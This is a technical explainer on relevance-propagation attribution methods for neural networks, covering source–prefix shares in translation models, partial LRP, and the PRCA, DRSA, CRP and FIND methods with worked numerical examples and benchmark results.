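A translation model chooses each word using both the source sentence and the prefix, the part of the translation it has already written. Relying too heavily on the prefix can lead to hallucinations, which are fluent translations that do not match the source. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured the balance between source and prefix by continuing the backward pass to the input tokens.

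The backward pass goes through the decoder first, and at each layer some relevance moves into the encoder through cross-attention. If the pass starts with 1 unit of relevance and three decoder layers send 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the encoder, the prefix receives the remaining 0.4. The 0.6 that reached the encoder is divided among the source words.

Source and prefix contributions can be compared because relevance is conserved. The scores of all source and prefix tokens add up to the starting value, so each group's total can be read as its share of the prediction. Scores without a fixed total can rank tokens, but their sums can't be read as shares. The first word has no prefix, so its source share is 100%.

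The shares also need to be non-negative, since a source share of 150% and a prefix share of −50% would be hard to interpret. The researchers therefore chose the alpha-beta rule:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark positive and negative contributions, which are summed separately. The researchers set α = 1 and β = 0, which gives the z⁺ rule. They had also tried equal weights, but the heatmaps did not look reasonable to them.

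For the softmax, normalisation and residual connections, they calculated contributions from a linear approximation:

zᵢⱼ = f(0)/n + (∂f/∂xᵢ)·xᵢ

Here f(0) is the operation's output when all n inputs are zero. In the earlier softmax example, the scores of 0.847 and 0 contribute 0.25 + 0.178 = 0.428 and 0.25, respectively, to the first attention weight. The second score therefore receives 37% of that weight's relevance, even though the score is zero.

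### What changes the source share

The experiments used English–French models trained on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs. The researchers averaged each result over 1,000 pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 and 23 tokens.

| Condition | Effect on the source share |
|---|---|
| Later words in the translation | Falls, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence token |
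| Prefix written by the model instead of a human translator | Rises |
| Prefix taken from an unrelated sentence | Falls sharply, even if the prefix is one token long |
| More training data | Generally rises |
| Random replacement of 10% of prefix tokens in training | Rises |

The result for unrelated prefixes fits the idea that hallucinating models neglect the source. One suspected cause is exposure bias. During ordinary training the model is always given a correct prefix, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Voita and colleagues compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, which avoids this mismatch by scoring whole translations generated by the model. Given an unrelated prefix, the model with minimum risk training had the highest source share. This agrees with earlier evidence from the translations themselves that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations.

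Models trained on more data also concentrated their source relevance on fewer words. The source end-of-sentence token had the most influence on the translation, followed by the two tokens just before it. Interpreting this token's score by its label can also mislead, because the token is a punctuation-like marker with no content of its own. It may help the model track the distance to the end of the sentence.

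During training, the share of relevance assigned to the source rather than the prefix first fell, then rose, and then changed slowly. The distribution of relevance was close to its final form after about 20,000 batches.

The absolute shares depend on the propagation rule, as the earlier comparison of the basic, w² and z⁺ rules showed. Differences between conditions are more informative because the same rule applies to both.

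### "Partial LRP" as a baseline

Chefer and colleagues call one of their baselines "partial LRP" and attribute it to the 2019 study, although the 2019 method gives one score per head and the baseline gives one score per position. The baseline runs standard LRP from the output back to the last attention map, the table of attention weights in the layer closest to the output, and uses the relevance of those weights as a heatmap. Their classifiers predict from a special classification token, so the heatmap shows the positions that this token reads from. It is therefore a map of late positions, like the first row of the "Eiffel Tower" table.

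"Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" proposes a method that propagates relevance through the whole network. At each layer, the method multiplies the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive values and averages over the heads. It adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, then multiplies the matrices of all layers together.

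The main test used ViT-base, an image transformer, and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The researchers masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the heatmaps with object outlines in 4,276 images, using pixel accuracy and intersection over union (IoU).

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
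|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 32.89 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Attention Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 57.94 |
| Chefer et al. | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 61.95 |

Partial LRP did worse than the new method on every measure but far better than full LRP, so with these rules, propagating relevance through the lower layers added more error than information. The new method also held up without the lower layers, reaching a pixel accuracy of 78.32 and a mean IoU of 59.93 when restricted to the last layer. Positions in late layers may be a reasonable substitute for image patches in these tests, because mixing information between neighbouring patches of the same object does little harm. Mixing could do more harm in text, where neighbouring words can have opposite meanings.

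Partial LRP's masking scores were also identical for the predicted and the correct class, which suggests that its heatmaps hardly depended on the starting value. On movie reviews, it highlighted both positive and negative words in the same sentence. Chefer and colleagues point out that this helped partial LRP in their text test, because the human annotators had marked whole sentences, but their own method still scored higher.

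A follow-up by the same group, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), introduced the GAE method from the earlier comparisons. GAE replaces relevance with the attention weights. On LXMERT, a model for images and text, adding LRP back made the image results slightly worse and did not significantly change the text results. The paper recommends leaving LRP out because it is complex to implement. This suggests that the 2020 method's performance came mostly from the gradients and the combination of layers rather than the propagation rules.

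### Which results depend on the early rules

The main objection to these early methods is that they double relevance in matrix products. Chefer and colleagues proved this for the basic rule in 2020. Achtibat and colleagues later raised the same objection to the 2017 study, whose rules the 2019 paper uses, and to the z⁺ rule of the 2020 source–prefix paper.

Chefer et al. (2020) correct the doubling by rescaling the two inputs' relevance totals in proportion to their absolute size. In a matrix product the totals are equal, so each input keeps half, as in AttnLRP's later rule. They also rescale at residual connections, where this is less effective. Suppose the stream holds (100, −99), a block adds (−99, 100), and each entry of the result has relevance 1. The basic rule gives the stream scores of 100 and −99 and the block scores of −99 and 100. Each pair sums to 1, so the rescaling leaves these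 large scores unchanged.

The ranking of the 2019 heads depends on conservation, because normalising within a layer removes only a factor that all its heads share, and relevance can reach the heads through different numbers of matrix products. The heads' roles do not depend on conservation, because the researchers defined them by attention weights, and neither do the pruning results.

Suppose head A affects the output only through the residual stream and has relevance 3, while head B acts through one later attention block and should have relevance 2, so their shares are 60% and 40%. If the later block doubles the relevance it passes back to B, B's relevance becomes 4 and the shares become 43% and 57%, which reverses the order. The pruning experiment supports the broader finding that a few heads account for most of the heads' effect on the output, but it cannot confirm their exact order.

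The source and prefix shares depend most directly on conservation. If the correct shares are 60% and 40%, an extra doubling of the source relevance changes them to 75% and 25%. Whether such doubling occurred depends on how the z⁺ rule handles the two matrices. The 2020 paper requires the fractions to sum to one across all inputs of an operation. Dividing relevance over both matrices together would meet this requirement, but treating them separately, as Achtibat and colleagues assume, would not. Comparisons between models with the same architecture are safer, since any distortion should be similar in both.

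A newer rule could still give incorrect shares. In an ablation on vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance and AttnLRP only 0.29. Such losses also change the balance between source and prefix unless they affect both equally.

Numerical instability is a smaller concern for these shares than the objection implies. In the Llama 2 test that produced relevance values of around 10¹⁵, Achtibat and colleagues changed only the softmax rule and kept AttnLRP's rules everywhere else. The z⁺ rule divides positive contributions by their own sum, so no input can receive more relevance than the neuron has. Large contributions that cancel therefore cannot produce such extreme values, as they can under the basic rule of the 2019 study.

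The backward pass of the partial LRP baseline crosses only one matrix product before it stops. The doubling therefore gives every attention weight twice the relevance it should have but leaves the ranking of the positions unchanged, so it cannot explain the baseline's scores.

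## Splitting relevance between subspaces: PRCA and DRSA

A pass that stops at a hidden layer shows how much relevance each position or attention head holds, but one position can hold several kinds of information. The vector at the word "banks" may carry the word's meaning, its plural form and information about earlier words, spread over the same neurons. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) divide the relevance at a hidden layer among subspaces and then propagate each part to the input separately. They developed the method for image classifiers, but it requires only an activation vector and a relevance score for each neuron.

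### Rotating the activations and back

The method inserts a virtual layer into the network. This layer multiplies the activation vector a by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates it into new coordinates without changing its length, and then rotates it back. The columns of the matrix are perpendicular directions of length one, and they fall into blocks U₁ to U_K, one for each subspace. The coordinates of a in subspace k are

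hₖ = Uₖᵀa

and rotating back gives

a′ = Σₖ Uₖhₖ = a

The virtual layer returns exactly the vector it received, so the model's output stays the same. Its only purpose is to let the backward pass assign relevance to each subspace separately.

Suppose an ordinary LRP pass has reached this layer and given each neuron j a relevance Rⱼ. Each entry a′ⱼ is a sum with one term per subspace, so the basic rule can divide Rⱼ among the subspaces in proportion to those terms. Adding up what subspace k receives from all neurons gives

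Rₖ = Σⱼ (hₖᵀ(Uₖ)ⱼ / a′ⱼ) · Rⱼ

where (Uₖ)ⱼ is row j of the block Uₖ. The ratio Rⱼ/a′ⱼ appears in every term. Chormai and colleagues collect these ratios in the context vector c, which describes how the model responds to a small change in each activation. The formula then becomes

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc)

The relevance of a subspace is therefore the dot product of two projections, one of the activation and one of the model's response to it.

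For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, with a = (3, 1) and c = (1, −0.5). The neurons have relevance 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, which add up to 2.5. The two subspaces are one-dimensional, spanned by (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

| Direction | Activation along it | Context along it | Relevance | Share of squared length | Share of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 80% | 40% |
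| (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 20% | 60% |

Most of the activation lies along the first direction, but the second has more of the relevance because the model responds three times as strongly to it. A subspace's relevance is negative when its activation and context point in opposite directions. This cannot happen if c is a positive multiple of a, because each subspace's relevance is then proportional to the squared length of its part of the activation.

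### From a subspace to the tokens

The second step continues from a subspace to the neurons that feed the virtual layer, and from there to the input. Applying the basic rule to the rotation hₖ = Uₖᵀa gives neuron i the relevance

Rᵢₖ = aᵢ · (UₖUₖᵀc)ᵢ

This is the usual product of activation and context, but it uses only the part of the context vector inside the subspace. In the example, that part is (0.25, 0.25) for the first direction and (0.75, −0.75) for the second. Multiplying by the activations 3 and 1 gives (0.75, 0.25) and (2.25, −0.75), which sum to the original (3, −0.5).

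The projection must apply to the context, not the activation. Projecting the activation and multiplying it by the full context would give (2, −1) and (1, 0.5). These scores still sum to 1.0 and 1.5, but they belong to the output side of the virtual layer, so propagating them further down would give the wrong token scores.

Below the virtual layer, the pass uses the usual rules. Suppose token A contributes 2 and token B contributes 1 to the first neuron's activation of 3, while A contributes −1 and B contributes 2 to the second neuron's activation of 1.

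| Starting relevance | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary LRP | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Ordinary LRP gives token B a score of zero, as if it had no effect on the output. The split shows that B has positive relevance through one direction and equal negative relevance through the other.

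The two sub-explanations add up to the ordinary one because the backward pass is linear in the relevance it starts from. Each rule multiplies the incoming relevance by factors such as zᵢⱼ/zⱼ, which depend only on the forward pass, so propagating the sum of two relevance vectors from the virtual layer gives the sum of their token scores. This holds for the epsilon and gamma rules, CP-LRP, and AttnLRP, including its softmax rule. Computing the sub-explanations takes one backward pass per subspace through the layers below the split.

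The sub-explanations add up to the ordinary token scores even when relevance is not conserved. If half of the first neuron's activation came from a bias instead of the tokens, the bias would absorb 0.375 of the first direction's relevance and 1.125 of the second's. This would leave the first direction with 0.625 units at the tokens and the second with 0.375, reversing their order at the layer where the split occurs. Comparisons between subspaces should therefore use their relevance at that layer.

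### When the parts do not add up

Additivity fails if the propagation rules depend on the relevance. The rescaling that Chefer and colleagues apply to matrix products is an example, because it uses the relevance totals of the two inputs. Additivity also fails for PA-LRP, because it keeps only positive scores, and dropping the negative ones before adding gives a different result from dropping them afterwards.

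The virtual layer also works with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but with a weaker guarantee. An exact second step would require too much computation with these methods, so Chormai and colleagues approximate each subspace's relevance with a simple function of the activations. Under suitable assumptions, the scores across all inputs and subspaces still add up to the output, but the subspace scores for a single input generally do not add up to that input's ordinary score.

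Overlapping directions cause double counting. If the second direction in the example were (1, 0) instead of (1, −1)/√2, the formula would assign it 3 × 1 = 3 units. The first direction would still have 1.0, so the total would be 4.0 instead of 2.5. When concept directions from another method overlap, Chormai and colleagues replace one of the two projections with a pseudo-inverse, a matrix that corrects for the overlap. This restores the total, but the split between directions depends on which projection is replaced. In the example, correcting the context projection gives the two directions −2.0 and 4.5, while correcting the activation projection gives them 0.5 and 2.0. Both pairs add up to 2.5, but the first direction's contribution to the output is negative in one and positive in the other.

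Dropping a subspace leaves some relevance unaccounted for. If only the first direction's relevance is propagated downwards, its scores account for 1.0 of the 2.5 units, leaving a residue of 1.5. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error leaves a similar gap.

Another problem arises when a neuron has relevance but almost no activation, because the context vector divides relevance by activation. Suppose the second neuron's activation were 0.001 and its relevance −0.1. Its context would be −100, and the two directions would receive about −148.5 and 151.4. These sum to the correct 2.9, but the individual values are useless. If the activation were exactly zero, the context would be undefined, so Chormai and colleagues set it to zero and require such neurons to have no relevance. The standard LRP rules meet this requirement, but rules that share a bias equally among the inputs do not, because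 they give relevance even to an input of zero.

The gradient-based implementations of LRP avoid the division, because their altered gradient at a layer already is the context vector.

### Single neurons as subspaces

The formulas do not specify which subspaces to use. The simplest choice is one subspace per neuron, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), masks relevance at a chosen layer by keeping the relevance of selected neurons and setting the rest to zero. It then continues the backward pass, like the pass restricted to h₁ in the first worked example.

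In the two-neuron example, the parts are 3 and −0.5, and they add up without any rotation because the neurons' axes are already perpendicular. In a convolutional image network, CRP selects channels instead of single neurons. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image. A user can also set conditions at several layers, for example to see which lower-level channels contribute to a "fur" channel when the network recognises a dog.

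Masking by channel assumes that each channel represents one concept, but Achtibat and colleagues found cases where this assumption is too simple. Four channels in VGG16, a convolutional network, responded to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel was active in both pictures but had little or no relevance in either. Grouping these channels by their activations would have merged features that the network uses to tell the two objects apart.

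A single channel can also serve several purposes. Channel 361 of a VGG16 network responded to white lettering, and the network used it to recognise safes, mops and other objects whose training photos often contained watermarks. It also used the channel for a puma's whiskers and spider webs. Removing the channel would therefore damage legitimate uses along with the spurious one.

In the CRP study, Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. They tested five explanation methods, with 25 participants for each.

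| Explanation | Correctly detected the border's influence | Correctly rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the relevance, because the CRP explanations also showed example images for each channel, while the other methods gave only a heatmap. Participants rated CRP as the least clear of the five methods, although they did best with it.

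### How PRCA finds its subspace

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find directions that combine many neurons. It chooses the directions along which the activations vary most. The uncentred version, which does not subtract the mean, chooses the directions with the largest average squared activation. Neither version measures whether the model uses the variation.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the subspace with the highest average relevance instead. Given activation and context vectors from many inputs, it solves

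maximise E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] subject to UᵀU = I

where E is the average over the inputs. The constraint keeps the directions perpendicular and of length one.

For a single direction u, the relevance is (uᵀa)(uᵀc), which equals uᵀ(acᵀ)u. Swapping a and c does not change this number, so it also equals

½ · uᵀ(acᵀ + caᵀ)u

The matrix in brackets is symmetric. Averaging it over the inputs gives

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

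and a standard result of linear algebra says that uᵀΣu is largest when u is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. A d-dimensional PRCA subspace consists of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. PRCA therefore needs no iterative training, only the solution of one eigenvalue problem.

A two-input example shows how PRCA differs from PCA. Suppose the activations are (1, 4) and (1, −4), and the context vector is (1, 0) for both inputs, so the model responds only to the first neuron, which has all of the relevance. The average squared activation is 1 for the first neuron and 16 for the second, so uncentred PCA selects the second. For PRCA, Σ has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it selects the first. If the context vector always equalled the activation vector, the two methods would find the same subspace.

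High relevance is not the same as complete relevance. For the single input a = (3, 1) with c = (1, −0.5), the matrix is

Σ = [6, −0.5; −0.5, −1]

with eigenvalues of about 6.04 and −1.04. Half of each is the relevance of its direction, so the first direction has 3.02 units and the second −0.52. PRCA collects more relevance than the layer's total of 2.5 by leaving the negative evidence in the residue.

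Chormai and colleagues saw the same effect in real networks. On VGG16 with LRP, a single PRCA direction carried 13.63 units of relevance on average and the full activation carried 11.47, leaving a residue of about −2.2. A PCA direction carried 1.81 units and a random direction 0.02. On NFNet-F0, a more recent image network, the PCA direction carried −2.22 units, compared with 11.29 for PRCA and 6.57 for the full activation. PRCA maximises relevance, so these numbers confirm that the optimisation works but don't show that its heatmaps are more accurate. A PRCA explanation is best read as the strongest evidence for the prediction, and it needs the residue to be complete.

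### What DRSA optimises

PRCA separates one subspace from the rest of the activation space. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole space into several subspaces that should each capture a different reason for the prediction. The user chooses the number and sizes of the subspaces.

For each subspace k and input n, DRSA computes the relevance and replaces negative values with zero. It then combines the results in two stages, using the generalised mean

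Mᵖ(t) = (average of tᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, large values dominate the mean, and with p = 0.5, small values have more influence. DRSA applies p = 2 over the inputs and p = 0.5 over the subspaces:

maximise M⁰·⁵ over k of (M² over n of R⁺ₖₙ) subject to UᵀU = I

The inner mean rewards a subspace that is highly relevant for some inputs instead of moderately relevant for all. The outer mean penalises concentrating all the relevance in one subspace. Three ways of dividing 8 units of relevance between two subspaces and two images illustrate both effects.

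| Subspace 1 on the two images | Subspace 2 on the two images | Inner means | DRSA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2.83 and 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 1 |

The first division scores highest because each subspace specialises in one image.

This objective has no closed-form solution. The search starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between a gradient step that improves the objective and a correction that makes the directions perpendicular again. It may end at a local optimum, so Chormai and colleagues ran it three times for 5,000 steps each and kept the best result. This took about 10 minutes for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536.

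DRSA is related to independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data has mostly small values and occasional extremes. The two methods are equivalent if the context vector equals the activation vector, the activations are standardised and uncorrelated, every subspace has one dimension, and the outer mean also uses p = 2. DRSA extends ICA to take the model's response into account, as PRCA does for PCA.

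### The image benchmarks

Chormai and colleagues tested both methods on 50 ImageNet classes and seven scene classes from Places365. For each class, they took 500 training images and sampled the activation and context vectors at 20 positions in each, which gave 10,000 pairs. The same rotation applied at every position. They then ran a deletion test on separate images, removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels and filling each gap from its surroundings. They scored the methods by the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better.

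The PRCA test limited each method to one direction. The baselines were a random direction, the most relevant channel (which CRP would select) and the first direction of uncentred PCA.

| Explanation from | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
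| PCA | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA gave the best single direction for every network, but on ResNet18, the network used for Places365, its lead was far smaller than the error bars, which were as large as 0.42. PCA did worse than a random direction on NFNet-F0, which is consistent with the negative relevance of PCA's direction there.

On VGG16 with LRP, a single PRCA direction scored better than the full activation. Chormai and colleagues attribute this to inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant features in the ordinary heatmap. The test also favours PRCA to some extent, because it counts only positive output for the class and PRCA leaves out much of the evidence against the class. The result is good evidence that PRCA finds what supports a prediction, but not that its heatmap explains the prediction more fully than the ordinary one.

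To evaluate DRSA, the researchers divided the activations into four subspaces and used each subspace's heatmap to select patches, which they removed at the same time. The output should fall fastest if the heatmaps highlight different parts of the object. The baselines included DSA, a version of DRSA that uses the activation in place of the context vector. Two others used subspaces based on human-labelled concepts: NetDissect, which matches channels to concepts, and Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which trains a classifier for each concept.

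| Subspaces | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one heatmap) | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | 3.30 | – | – |
| IBD | – | – | – | 2.57 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

On VGG16 with LRP, random subspaces lowered the score from 5.97 to 4.07, about 60% of DRSA's improvement over a single heatmap. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using four heatmaps at once, however the subspaces are chosen. Comparing DRSA with DSA gives the fairest measure of what the context vector adds. DRSA was 12% better than DSA on VGG16 with LRP and no better on NFNet-F0. In further tests on VGG16, with three different layers and between 2 and 16 subspaces, DRSA generally did better than DSA.

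The benchmark equates separate reasons with separate places in the image. This makes sense for a basketball photo, where DRSA found separate subspaces for the court, outfits, faces and ball. It would suit text less well, because a model may use the same word for two reasons. In "She walks", "walks" conveys both an action and the present tense, so two good subspaces could both give it high relevance.

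### Watermarks, butterflies and altered heatmaps

Chormai and colleagues also applied DRSA to VGG16, which partly recognises cartons by the Chinese watermarks on many of the training photos. When they split the relevance into four subspaces, one clearly highlighted the watermark. The relevance in that subspace separated 42 photos with watermarks from 58 without them at an AUROC of 0.909, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best cluster from SpRAy, an older method that groups whole heatmaps, reached 0.842.

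The researchers then used the subspace to correct the classifier. They subtracted from the carton logit only the part of the subspace's relevance that exceeded its average for carton images, because the subspace also contained some legitimate evidence. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the photos of crates, envelopes, packets and safes had reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on images with artificial watermarks recovered 4.8 points, but someone had to create those images. DRSA needed no labels to find its subspaces, though a person still had to recognise which one captured the watermark.

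In another case, DRSA found eight subspaces for six kinds of butterfly. A subspace matched a species if the top quarter of that species' relevance scores exceeded the 85th percentile for all the butterflies. This gave ten matches. One subspace responded to white dots, which monarchs and admirals share, and another to an orange and black texture specific to monarchs. An ordinary heatmap could show that the wings mattered but could not separate these patterns.

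The last case used PRCA on explanations that an attacker had manipulated. Changes too small for people to see in a photo of a Tibetan terrier can make its heatmap resemble that of a different image while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. Across 50 photos, the heatmap from the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the attacker's target. The positive part of the residue resembled the target, while the negative part cancelled some of the original. Adding more PRCA directions brought the target back, so the protection depended on keeping the subspace very small. The test covered one class and one layer, and the attacker did not try to defeat the PRCA step because they did not know about it.

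### What changes for language models

All the evidence for PRCA and DRSA in the paper comes from images. The formulas also apply to a residual stream, with token positions in place of image positions, but the image results don't establish how good the subspaces would be there.

Results for PCA in language models give some reason to take the model's response into account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that PCA did worse than most baselines at detecting concepts and at steering models towards them. It explains that variance misses much of the information that matters only in certain contexts, and that real features often overlap, while PCA's directions must be perpendicular. PRCA and DRSA address the first problem with the context vector but share the second, because their additivity depends on perpendicular directions.

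Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) also learns perpendicular directions, but it selects them through interventions. As *RAVEL* (2024) describes it, DAS runs a language model on one text while replacing the coordinates in a candidate subspace with those from a second text. It adjusts the directions until the model's answer about a chosen attribute, such as the continent of a city, matches the second text. The resulting subspace has been shown to affect the answer, which high relevance alone does not guarantee. DAS does not trace that effect to input tokens, but its subspace can be used as Uₖ in the relevance formula, which holds for any set of perpendicular directions.

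## Starting from a hidden feature instead of the output

PRCA and DRSA divide relevance propagated back from the output, so they show which tokens affected the output through a subspace. Starting the backward pass at a hidden feature instead shows which tokens produced that feature.

Starting from a hidden feature can give tokens very different relevance scores than starting from the output. Suppose a feature that responds to French has an activation of 2 at each of two positions. Token A produced the first activation and token B the second, but later layers use only the second. A pass that starts from both activations gives each token 2 units of relevance, while a pass from the output, restricted to this feature, gives token A none.

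### Starting values for neurons, directions and subspaces

For a single neuron j, the starting value is its activation aⱼ, and every other neuron in the layer starts at zero. Achtibat and colleagues traced the neuron for cold this way.

A feature often lies along a direction that combines many neurons. If u is a direction of length one, the starting value is the activation along it:

u·a = Σⱼ uⱼaⱼ

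Neuron j starts with its own term in this sum, uⱼaⱼ.

A subspace has several directions, so its activation is a vector instead of a number. A suitable starting value is the squared length of that vector. If p = UUᵀa is the projection of the activation onto the subspace, then

‖Uᵀa‖² = Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ

and neuron j starts with aⱼpⱼ.

In the two-neuron example from the last section, a = (3, 1). Token A contributes 2 to the first neuron and −1 to the second, while token B contributes 1 and 2. The projection of a onto the direction (1, 1)/√2 is p = (2, 2).

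| Starting value | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of neuron 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation along (1, 1)/√2 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 2.83 |
| Squared length of the projection onto (1, 1)/√2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Squared length of the whole activation | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

For a single direction, squaring only multiplies every score by u·a, which is 2.83 here. If u·a is negative, this flips the sign of every score. For example, if u·a is −2, its square is 4, and the tokens that pushed it below zero get positive scores. The unsquared value is therefore better for a single direction whose sign has a meaning.

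Starting each neuron with pⱼ, its entry in the projection, causes two problems. The entries don't add up to a useful number. They sum to 4 for the direction (1, 1)/√2 but to zero for (1, −1)/√2, where the entries are 1 and −1. The pass also has to divide each neuron's relevance by its activation, and the ratio pⱼ/aⱼ grows without bound as aⱼ approaches zero.

Suppose the second neuron's activation were 0.001, the sum of contributions of 2 and −1.999. Its entry in the projection would be about 1.5, so the ratio would be about 1,500 and the two contributions would receive about 3,000 and −3,000. Starting with aⱼpⱼ would give them about 3 and −3, because the activation cancels out of the ratio.

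In a gradient-based implementation, the user sets the gradient at the layer to u or p and backpropagates from there. Differentiating the squared length directly gives 2p, which doubles every score. Treating p as a constant in the product a·p avoids the doubling.

### When both passes rank the tokens alike

For one direction at one position, the pass from the output gives the token scores from the feature's pass multiplied by u·c, where c is the context vector. This product is the output's response to the direction. In the example it is 0.35, so the feature's scores of 0.71 and 2.12 become the 0.25 and 0.75 found in the last section. A negative response would reverse the ranking of the tokens, and a response of zero would make all the scores zero.

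With more directions or positions, the two passes can rank tokens differently. In the last row of the table, both tokens receive 5 units because they contributed equally to the whole activation vector. In the pass from the output, token A received 2.5 and token B received nothing, because B's effects on the output cancel.

### Finding faulty features in text classifiers

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) started LRP at hidden features to help people repair text classifiers. Its main classifiers were small convolutional networks with 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each filter's highest response in the text became one feature, and a final layer combined the 30 features using separate weights for each class.

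The researchers used the epsilon rule to trace each feature back to the words of every training text, and collected the phrases that produced the feature in a word cloud. The final layer's weights showed which class the feature supported. Ten crowd workers then judged which class each word cloud suited. If the majority's answer did not match the weights, the researchers disabled the feature and retrained the final layer.

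| Task | Features disabled, out of 30 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from biographies | 11.3 | Macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 |
| | | Gender gap in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Abusive or harmless posts | 12 | Macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| | | Gender gap in false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 |
| Christianity or atheism, newsgroup posts | 14.3 | Macro F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
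| Same classifier, tested on web pages | | Macro F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The atheism features had learned people's names, such as Keith and Gregg, which did not help on the web pages. The abuse classifier became more biased because the workers kept many features that responded to abusive phrases about women. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words, the gap in false positives fell to 0.205, but macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, fell to 0.743.

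A separate experiment tested whether people could judge features from the word clouds. Workers rated the features of a restaurant review classifier. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743. The rise is well within the variation between training runs, but the fall suggests that the ratings identified useful features.

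These results are weaker evidence for LRP than they appear. Each convolutional feature comes from a single phrase that the network selects. The word clouds showed that phrase, sized by the feature's activation. They did not use LRP's division of relevance among the words, so any method that found the selected phrase would have produced the same word clouds.

The researchers also tested recurrent networks that read each text in both directions, where a feature can depend on words anywhere in the text. For these networks, the word clouds relied on LRP scores, showing the three words with the most positive scores and the three with the most negative scores from each text. The ratings were much less informative. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues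 suggest that the word clouds may not have described these features accurately. Transformer features are closer to this case because they can also depend on the whole text.

### Tracing a sparse autoencoder's features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder vector w and a decoder vector d for each feature. The encoder computes the feature's activation z from the model's activation a, usually with a bias b:

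z = ReLU(w·a + b)

The decoder then adds z·d to the reconstruction. A pass that explains what produced the feature starts at z and goes down through the encoder, so it doesn't involve the decoder. The feature's effect on the output depends on the decoder, and the feature's relevance to the output is z·(d·c).

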